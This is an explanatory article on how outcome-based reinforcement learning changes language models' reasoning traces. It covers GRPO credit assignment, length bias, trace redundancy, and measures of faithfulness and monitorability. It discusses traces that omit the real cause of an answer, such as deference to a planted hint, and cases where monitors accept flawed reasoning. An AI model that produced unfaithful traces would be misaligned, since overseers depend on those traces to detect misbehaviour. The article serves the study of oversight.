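# How outcome-based reinforcement learning can make visible reasoning uninformative

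## How reasoning models are trained, and what can go wrong with the reasoning they show

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Given the question "what is 17 × 24?", it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, then answer 408. Researchers call this working a chain of thought (CoT) or reasoning trace, "trace" for short. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach well known. Both owe much of their skill at mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training updates the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

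The score very often depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer earns full marks whether the reasoning before it is clear, muddled or absent. Developers also read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour, so the effect of this training on traces matters in practice. Depending on the task and the details of the reward, traces have become longer, shorter or more formulaic, or have lost their influence on the answer, and telling these effects apart takes some care.

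### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model takes the prompt and all the tokens written so far and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training assigns credit, Zhang (2026) describes this as a decision process in which the state at step *t* is the prompt and the first *t* − 1 generated tokens, the action is token *t*, and the reward arrives only after the last token.

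A written token is therefore also an input. Once the model has written "340", every later step can use it, and the model can add 68 without working out 17 × 20 again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as a form of working memory, basing this on the structure of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. Within one step, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. Later steps can use intermediate results from earlier tokens, but each layer can use only results from the layers below it. A result from a high layer can reach the low layers again only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace somewhere.

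Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. It doesn't guarantee that people can understand what passes through the trace, or that all the relevant reasoning appears there. It also doesn't apply to tasks short enough for the model to complete within its layers. The model may still write a trace for these tasks, but it doesn't need one to reach the answer.

### One score for the whole response

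An outcome-based reward depends only on the model's final answer. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is outcome-based training on tasks whose answers a program can check, by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The team prompted the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags, and gave equal weight to rewards for a correct answer and for using the tags properly. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The team deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

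The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. For each question the model writes a group of responses (16 in the case of R1-Zero), and each response *i* gets a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response, which measures how it did against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

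Here *G* is the number of responses and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Every token in the response receives this same advantage. If it is positive, the update raises the probability of each of those tokens in its context, and if it is negative, the update lowers it. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy, but neither safeguard depends on whether a sentence in the trace was any use. (The original formula has a bias on response length as well, which matters for why R1-Zero's traces grew.)

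Take the multiplication again, with four invented responses, two of them correct.

| Response | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408. | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Let me plan this carefully and then check my work. | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 58. 340 + 58 = 398. | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Let me plan this carefully and then check my work. | 418 | 0 | −1 |

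The mean reward is 0.5 and each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are plus or minus 1. (If one response in four were correct, it would get about +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four were correct, every advantage would be zero.) In response A, the useful products and the full stops all get +1. In B, the stock sentence gets +1 although it contains no arithmetic. In C, the correct first line gets −1, as does the slip that follows it.

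Zhang calls this equal credit "a crude approximation" that nonetheless works for shorter responses. It works because errors in assigning credit average out over many groups. Correct partial products appear more often in right responses than in wrong ones, so the updates favour them overall. The stock sentence appears once in a right response and once in a wrong one, so its two updates roughly cancel. Training therefore doesn't consistently encourage or discourage idle text, which can persist, drift, or spread because it happens to appear in responses that succeed for other reasons.

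The answer tokens get credit too. If the model computed 408 in response B directly from the question, the update strengthens that computation, and over time the answer may depend less on the trace.

*RAGEN* (2025) reports a case of undeserved credit. It trained language-model agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In one three-turn run, the agent wrote incoherent plans, such as "pushing the target", and made false assumptions about the game. Its moves happened to put the box in place anyway, and it received the reward.

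An obvious remedy is to grade each step. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this, using a separate model to score the steps and summing the scores from each token onward to get that token's advantage. The two lines in response C could then receive different advantages. But the R1 team avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because models under heavy training had found ways to exploit them, and Korbak and colleagues warn that shaping the trace directly could make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches its decisions.

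### Shorter, formulaic, idle

Training can change a trace in three ways that people often confuse, though none implies the others. The trace can get shorter. It can become formulaic, opening with the same plan and closing with the same check whatever the question. It can also stop carrying information, so that the answer would be the same without it and a reader learns nothing from it.

The length of a trace doesn't show whether the answer depends on it. A small model that can't multiply two-digit numbers in a single step might write only "340 + 68" for 17 × 24, but would get the answer wrong if that trace were deleted. A larger model asked for the capital of Australia might write three hundred words on the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, and would still answer Canberra without them. Formulaic reasoning can also be useful or useless. Schoolbook long multiplication follows a rigid template,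 but the answer depends on the digits written into it. The term ritualistic reasoning is best reserved for traces that keep the form of reasoning, with its stock plans and checks, but add nothing to the answer. Vestigial reasoning, a term from an experiment on loan approvals, refers to patterns that training once reinforced but that no longer help.

Length is the easiest of the three to measure, which is probably why it is so often used as a proxy for the other two. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a penalty on long traces. A second model rated how complete and readable the traces were on a combined scale from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The shorter traces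 therefore lost some information, but hardly any on MMLU-Pro.

### Four properties of a trace

Causal importance is how much the model's answer changes when someone cuts or alters its trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn this into a number. They stop a trace of *T* tokens after the first *k*, force the model to answer, and record the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* of the answer it originally gave. Then they compare that with *p<sub>T</sub>*, the probability after the full trace, and average over all the cuts:

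$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The distributions here have two outcomes, the original answer and any other answer. The score is zero if the original answer has probability 0.98 from the first token to the last, and high if that probability stays near 0.1 until the closing lines and then jumps to 0.98.

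Sufficiency measures whether an outside reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues remove any explicit statement of the answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the model's two guesses agree, the trace counts as sufficient. They call the measure permissive because a trace can pass with steps missing. A low score is more informative than a high one, because it means the trace is too vague to work from.

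A trace is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is the hardest property to establish because it requires comparing the text with a computation that nobody can read directly.

Monitorability is how well a monitor, meaning a person or model that reads a reasoning trace, can infer properties of the behaviour of the model that produced it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that this depends on the monitor as much as on the model being observed, so a better monitor can learn more from the same trace.

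The Canberra essay is sufficient without being causally important. Any reader can tell what answer it is heading toward, but the model didn't need it to get there. The reverse is true of a trace in vague shorthand ("apply the second rule, then swap as before") when the model's answer depends on it but a stranger can infer nothing from it.

A trace can have both properties and still be unfaithful. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and mentions that a professor guessed 418. The model writes that 17 × 4 is 78, adds it to 340, and answers 418. A reader can recover the answer from the trace, and correcting the 78 might well change that answer. But if the professor's guess caused the error, the trace omits the real cause. How monitorable the trace is also depends on what the reader is checking for, because a reader can find the error by checking the arithmetic but would find no sign of undue deference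 to the professor.

Monitoring doesn't require full faithfulness, however. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that skips writing 2 × 2 = 4 in the middle of a long multiplication. The trace omits a step, but a monitor that can multiply two by two loses nothing. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, likewise treats the trace as a scratchpad for memory and planning, and considers faithfulness in every scenario more than most safety analyses need.

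Monitoring can also fail when nothing is missing from the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three OpenAI models grade other models' analyses of possible security holes in code. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. On one set of 59 analyses, they matched the human grade 42% of the time. Always guessing the most common grade would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow. The jury accepted this claim, but no overflow occurs because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. A human expert who saw the same material rejected the claim.

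### Cutting and corrupting the trace

The standard tests of whether a model uses its trace go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic that predates the current reasoning models. The main model tested was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, which wrote traces because the prompt contained the words "Let's think step by step". The team collected 100 traces for each question across eight multiple-choice tasks, then altered them in four ways.

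Researchers cut the trace after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. In another test, they replaced the whole trace with dots to see whether the extra computing steps alone helped. They also had a model reword the trace, in case the original wording encoded hidden information.

The planted mistakes illustrate the method best. In one question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find what share of the whole population has at least four. The original trace multiplied the two percentages and reached the correct answer, 7.2%. When the 24% in the trace was changed to 20%, the model computed 6%, found that this was not one of the options, and picked 4.67%. It followed the altered trace even though the question still contained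 the correct figure.

The dots didn't improve accuracy and the rewording made little difference, so neither extra computation nor information hidden in the wording explained why traces helped. The results of the first two tests varied enormously by task. In the table, a score of zero would mean that interfering with the trace never changed the answer, and higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the trace.

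| Task | Score, cut traces | Score, planted mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three least affected tasks. Trace length can't explain much of this difference, since 89% of the traces were three to six sentences long. Greater reliance on the trace also didn't always mean greater benefit from it, as LogiQA answers depended heavily on traces that barely improved them.

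Model size also affected how much models relied on their traces. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than one with 175 billion did. On sums of varying difficulty, larger models relied on the trace less, and all the models relied on it less when the sums were easier. A model probably relies on its trace when it can't do the task without one, an explanation that recurs in much of the later work on outcome-based training. The size pattern, however, comes from a single company's family of models, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tested whether it generalizes.

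Lanham and colleagues cautioned that the tests do not prove whether a trace describes the model's reasoning correctly, because they could not observe the model's actual computation independently. If the answer stays the same wherever the trace is cut, the Lanham tests suggest that the trace came after the answer was settled, but it could still be accurate, and a trace that the answer does depend on could still be misleading. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) supports this caution. It compared two models on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. The first model's traces openly acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the second's in 54.3%. When the researchers blocked the answer from drawing on the trace, the first model's answers changed less, so that test alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

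### Outside readers and internal states

Other tests, such as the stripped-answer test for sufficiency, leave the trace intact and give it to another reader. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by giving a second model the first model's trace and answer for one question and having it predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question. If the trace reports the real grounds for the answer, the second model should predict more accurately with the trace than with the answer alone. To measure monitorability, the same study changes something in the prompt that shifts the answer, then checks whether a monitor reading only the trace can detect the influence.

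The remaining approach is to look inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, to detect whether particular content is present. Li and colleagues fed a model's own security analyses back through it and trained probes to tell whether a given reasoning step, such as identifying a vulnerability, appeared in the trace. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a classifier that saw only the text did about as well. The model had just read the trace, so its activations would reflect the trace's content whether or not that content had helped produce the answer.

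Intervening on the activations is more informative. When the team neutralized the internal direction associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen directions. The margin is narrow (p = 0.051), but the result is evidence linking the internal counterpart of a written step to the answer that followed, which reading the trace could not provide.

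## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: why reasoning got longer

Outcome-based training is best known for making reasoning longer, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the standard example. The DeepSeek team described the model in January 2025, and again in *Nature* that September. Its responses grew steadily longer over training while its accuracy rose. Some of this growth probably came from the model learning to think longer because doing so helps, but common versions of the training algorithm also favour long wrong answers over short ones.

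### The case that longer thinking helped

The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to continue text. They made 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions, using the reward that did not depend on the content of the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common answer from several attempts. The model improved most on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, accuracy at level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy at levels 1 to 3 reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

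The wording of the traces also changed. The team counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "mistake", "check" and "wait", and found that their use rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the longer thinking to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

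A change to the token limit during training supports this reading. Until step 8,200, the team cut responses off at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit, and both length and accuracy jumped. A response cut off before its answer can't earn the reward for a correct one, so the model had probably been running out of room on problems it could otherwise solve. The jump also shows that length depended partly on a limit the team set.

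The reflective language is weaker evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning, and found that it already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". It may have picked up the habit from its training text, since the DeepSeek team acknowledges that this contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. R1-Zero reflected more often, but not always to any benefit. Liu and colleagues took questions on which it sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. (A model might reflect mostly when it is already in trouble, so this doesn't show that reflection is useless.)

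### Dividing by length

Liu and colleagues also found a more mechanical reason for traces to grow. Leaving out the limits on how far an update can move the model, GRPO maximizes

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} w_{i,t}$$

The first sum runs over the responses in a group and the second over the tokens in each response. As before, *G* is the group size and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the advantage of response *i*. The length of that response in tokens is |*o<sub>i</sub>*|. The weight *w<sub>i,t</sub>* is the probability of token *t* under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated the response. Dividing by |*o<sub>i</sub>*| spreads the advantage of each response over its tokens.

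Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token of the short answer receives a penalty of 0.01, and each token of the long one a penalty of 0.001. Suppose also that the two answers were identical until the short one continued with "So the answer is" and the long one with "Wait". Training discourages "So" ten times as strongly as "Wait", although both led to a wrong answer. Over many updates, the model's wrong answers get longer. Training pushes correct answers to get shorter, because a short correct answer receives more credit per token than a long one. The overall effect depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, and a model that still fails most of its questions has many more wrong answers to learn from.

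GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. This gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops both divisions.

They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, the corrected version, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on MATH questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At first, responses got longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. When the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. With a Llama model that had been pretrained on extra mathematical text, accuracy and length again rose together under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO removed much of the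 growth in length.

So the division by length explains the late growth in these runs but not the early growth, which is better evidence that length was useful. Without the two divisions, the average update follows the slope of the expected reward. Apart from sampling noise and the limits on update size, it makes stopping at a given point less likely only if continuing leads to a correct answer more often. Longer responses were therefore probably getting more reward at that stage, though this doesn't show which parts of the extra text were responsible.

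It is harder to say how much of R1-Zero's own growth in response length came from the division by length. The original GRPO formula in *DeepSeekMath* includes this division. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a single unit and doesn't divide by length, but the paper doesn't make clear which version the training code used. One hint comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared the lengths of the base model's and R1-Zero's responses to MATH questions, using string length rather than token count.

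| Response | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

If the division had been the main cause, wrong answers should have lengthened faster than correct ones, as they did in the small-model experiment. In R1-Zero, both lengthened at the same rate. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero solved most of the questions that the base model had missed, so its correct answers include harder problems. Still, the division alone doesn't seem to explain the figures.

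The same problem occurs in implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations, and all five divided by response length even though PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every chunk of text has the same length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traces the bias largely to wrong answers, finding that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. DAPO, a later algorithm, gives every token across all responses the same weight, but *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both DAPO and Dr. GRPO as only partial remedies.

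### Problems the model can't solve

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) studied how problem difficulty affects response length. They used PPO to further train a small reasoning model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate R1's outputs) on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Each wrong answer earned −0.5. These rewards gave the model no information about how to solve the problems, but its responses still got longer, and the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) fell as they did.

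The explanation lies in how PPO hands out blame. A second network predicts the eventual reward from each point in the response, and PPO credits each token according to how the outcome compares with the prediction. A setting λ makes this credit fade with distance from the end. At the usual value of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets less than 1% of the credit that the last token gets. If the predictions are fairly steady, the total blame for a wrong answer comes to about 0.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 10, however long the response is. The software then averages over all *T* tokens:

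$$\text{average loss} \approx \frac{10}{T}$$

A wrong response of 1,000 tokens has a loss of about 0.01, and one of 10,000 tokens has a loss of about 0.001. The model can therefore reduce its loss by writing more, without getting closer to the answer.

The accounts by Liu and Fatemi disagree less than their wording suggests. Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu's account of GRPO because a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger denominator. That is true of the total penalty, since 1,000 penalties of 0.001 add up to the same −1 as 100 penalties of 0.01. But Liu's argument concerns the penalty on each token, which does shrink. The PPO result also depends on averaging over length, which Liu and colleagues call a mistake, because without averaging the total penalty would stay near 10 at any length.

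Fatemi and colleagues also point out that the marker that ends a response is itself a token, so training makes the model less likely to stop at that point if the response was wrong and more likely if it was right. This applies to GRPO with or without the division.

Unsolvable problems have a different effect under GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero. If all the responses in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero, and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model still affects training. When Fatemi and colleagues trained on the same kind of unsolvable problems with GRPO, responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short responses incur a smaller drift penalty. So penalizing wrong answers to R1-Zero's hardest questions can't have lengthened its traces until at least one of the 16 attempts at a question succeeded.

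On problems that the model sometimes solved, responses instead got shorter as accuracy rose. This happened under both algorithms on all three training sets, each made up of four AIME problems, with initial success rates averaging 37.5%, 25% and 16%. The team then tried to use this effect to shorten the responses of wordy models. They trained two distilled versions of R1 with PPO on just eight MATH problems, using a reward that didn't depend on length.

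| Benchmark | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

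Average length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Average accuracy was preserved, as Fatemi and colleagues report, but a large gain on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raised that average. On the three mathematics benchmarks, both models lost between one and about three points. The team also chose which training checkpoints to report partly for their short responses. Even so, if a model loses more than half its tokens and about three points of accuracy, most of those tokens were adding little to its accuracy.

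### A theorem about never stopping

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that any reward that ignores length makes overthinking optimal, whatever the algorithm or data.

The argument uses a simplified model of reasoning in which a problem requires *K* successful steps. At each moment, the reasoner takes one of three actions. ADVANCE attempts a useful step, which succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the other attempts. IDLE produces text that makes no progress, such as a restatement or a redundant check. STOP ends the trace and gives the answer. The reward is 1 if at least *K* attempts have succeeded by then and 0 otherwise, regardless of the trace's length. The theorem is that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal.

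The proof shows how to improve any strategy with a finite expected length. Whenever the original strategy would stop with fewer than *K* successes, the new one keeps attempting steps until it has *K*. Each attempt has a fixed chance *p* of working, so the new strategy reaches *K* with probability 1. The original makes only finitely many attempts, and if it makes *M* of them, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>. The original therefore sometimes fails, so it can't be optimal.

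This proof has a gap. The improved strategy requires knowing how many attempts have worked, and a reasoner that knows this can stop as soon as it has *K* successes. On average, it needs at most *K*/*p* more attempts after the original would have stopped. It therefore has a finite expected length and a perfect score, which contradicts the theorem. But the calculation for the original strategy assumes that the decision to stop doesn't depend on which attempts worked.

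The conclusion does hold for a reasoner that can't tell whether its steps succeeded. Suppose a problem needs three successes and each attempt works half the time. This reasoner is right 50% of the time after 5 attempts, about 95% after 10 and 99.98% after 20. Another attempt always improves its odds, so no stopping point is best. A reasoner that can recognize success stops after six attempts on average and is always right. Real models fall between the two, since they can check a sum but may not notice a flawed assumption.

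Zhai and colleagues explain that real models eventually stop because the context window, which caps how much text a model can handle at once, keeps traces finite. R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 is consistent with this, because its traces grew as soon as the cap rose. But a reasoner that couldn't tell when it had succeeded would fill the whole window every time, and real models don't. In the same study, about half of DeepSeek-R1's responses to MATH-500 problems had fewer than 500 words, under a limit of 8,192 tokens. This suggests that the model has some ability to tell when it is done.

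The simplified model also assumes that further thinking never does harm. A real model can abandon a correct answer or get stuck repeating itself. When Zhai and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's responses by length, accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth tenths and 44.4% in the longest tenth. Hard problems lead to long responses, so the extra text may not have caused the failures, but the theorem assumes that it never could.

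A weaker claim still holds, and it already follows from how GRPO assigns credit. When the reward ignores length, text that doesn't contribute to the answer can persist. Developers can change this by penalizing length, but that creates other problems.

### How much of a trace the model needs

The measurements in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* don't depend on the theorem. The team collected three responses per problem from four reasoning models, on 60 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, and kept the 1,880 that were correct. They divided each trace into steps at paragraph breaks and at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". Then they cut each trace after every step in turn and forced the model to answer, much as Lanham and colleagues had done. If *N* is the number of steps and *k*\* is the smallest number that produced the correct answer, the redundancy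 of the trace is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

In one example, the problem says that log *x*² is defined for *x* < *a* or *x* > *b* and asks for *a* + *b*. The first step of DeepSeek-R1's trace contained the fact that *x* can be anything except zero, which means *a* and *b* are both 0 and so is their sum. The trace continued for another 85 steps, so its redundancy was 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%.

The table gives the averages. The last column shows the results of repeating the MATH-500 test with a different reader, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that doesn't write a separate reasoning trace.

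| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500, easiest level | MATH-500, hardest level | MATH-500, outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 94.7% | 84.7% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 73.1% | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 93.9% | 82.6% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, a single step was enough for at least half of the correct traces. The models may not have needed a trace at all on those problems, but the test can't confirm this because it starts at one step and doesn't measure how well they answer without any.

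DeepSeek-R1 needed more of its trace on harder problems, with an average of 1.6 steps at the easiest level of MATH-500 and 19 at the hardest. It needed all 45 steps on one problem about converting between number bases. This fits the pattern the Lanham tests found in older models. It also means a single redundancy figure for a model depends heavily on which problems the testers chose.

High redundancy doesn't mean that the model could have stopped earlier. The researchers could identify the first step where the correct answer appeared because they already knew the answer, which the model did not. They also tried a rule that doesn't require knowing the answer, stopping once two steps in a row ended with the same number. This cut DeepSeek-R1's text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate result before its final calculation. Some checks that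 look redundant in a correct trace would have caught an error in another one.

The team also deleted single steps from the middle of traces, which changed the answer for at most 8.9% of steps in any combination of model and benchmark. This low rate is less striking given that later steps often repeat what an earlier one established, and the end of a trace usually contains the answer.

The outside reader's results bear more directly on what other people can learn from a trace. GPT-4o mini needed far more of Qwen3's traces than Qwen3 did. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading its own style. A simpler possibility is that Qwen3 is better at mathematics and could solve many of the problems from the question alone. If so, its early answers didn't depend on the trace, and the later steps had little causal importance for Qwen3, even though GPT-4o mini needed some of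 them to find the answer.

So redundancy is no better than length as a measure of how informative a trace is. R1-Zero's longer traces could contain more of the working that its answers depended on, more text that they didn't depend on, or both, and the length curve would look the same in each case. Redundant text can also be useful to a reader. In the 85 extra steps on log *x*², DeepSeek-R1 considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm and whether the formula could be read another way. The answer didn't require any of this, but someone checking how the model had interpreted the question could learn it only from those steps.

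## Image classification and length penalties: why reasoning gets shorter

Reinforcement learning lengthened R1-Zero's reasoning traces, but it can also shorten traces for two reasons. Sometimes the task doesn't need written steps, and rewarding correct answers alone is enough to make them disappear. In other cases, developers penalize length, so a short correct answer earns more reward than a long one. The drop in trace length looks much the same in both cases, but a monitor may lose no useful information in the first and a good deal in the second.

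### Naming what is in a picture

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, trained the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model that takes images and text. One of their main tests was image classification, in which the model had to pick the right label for a picture from a list. They used 11 datasets, including flowers, pet breeds, car models and satellite photographs, and trained on only four examples of each class.

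The prompt and reward closely followed R1-Zero's. A response earned 1 point for using the reasoning and answer tags properly and 1 for the right label, regardless of its length. Yet response length dropped sharply at particular training steps, and accuracy rose markedly at the same steps.

The curve alone doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless, because GRPO's division by length can also shorten the responses of a model that is mostly right. A better test is to train a model without any reasoning and see whether it performs worse. Li and colleagues did this with a prompt that asked for the answer directly and a reward of 1 only if the whole output matched the label exactly, so a response that included any reasoning would not have earned the reward.

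The small model's average accuracy across the 11 datasets was 62.2% before training, 81.3% after training with reasoning and 84.4% after training without it. Training without reasoning gave higher accuracy on nine datasets, the same on aircraft and lower only on pets. Its largest advantage was on car models, with 92.5% accuracy compared with 80.2% for training with reasoning. Training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, took 94 minutes without reasoning and 1,587 with it.

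The team repeated the comparison on other visual tasks. The table's classification row averages the four datasets on which they tested both model sizes.

| Task | 2B, reasoning | 2B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 7B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 71.5% | 78.9% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| CVBench (counting, depth, distance) | 70.4% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| PuzzleVQA (visual patterns) | 52.5% | 70.9% | 66.6% | 80.7% |
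| AlgoPuzzleVQA (algorithmic puzzles) | 27.7% | 29.2% | 24.8% | 29.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 44.9% | 48.8% | 64.6% | 59.1% |
| MathVision (harder mathematics) | 16.5% | 13.5% | 21.7% | 18.1% |

Reasoning helped where the model had to calculate. The larger model scored higher with reasoning on both mathematics tests, and nearly 12 points higher on the word problems within MathVista. Even the small model improved on those word problems, though its overall MathVista score fell. The team capped mathematics responses at 512 tokens, so the benefit might have been larger with a higher limit.

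The puzzle results are more surprising because puzzles seem to require reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that the puzzles need visual reasoning, which a model may garble when putting it into words, or that a 7B model is still too weak at them. The traces partly support both explanations. The small model's reasoning was mostly trivial and contributed nothing to the answer. In some of the larger model's responses, the trace reached one answer and the answer tags contained another. These mismatches were more common in reasoning tasks such as puzzles than in classification. When they occurred, the final answer was right much more often than the one in the trace, so the model apparently had a better way of reaching the answer than the reasoning it wrote down.

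Training with reasoning made the models worse, which shouldn't have happened if the reasoning had no effect. Some of the harm happened when the models answered, since giving the reasoning-trained models an empty trace improved their scores on CVBench and the puzzles. Those scores were still well below those of the models trained to answer directly, so the rest of the harm must have happened during training. In another variant, the model answered first and reasoned afterwards, and the small model's CVBench score was in between, at 73.7%. One plausible explanation is that the reward reinforced or discouraged a lot of text that had little to do with whether the label was right, which made it harder for the models to learn to choose the right label.

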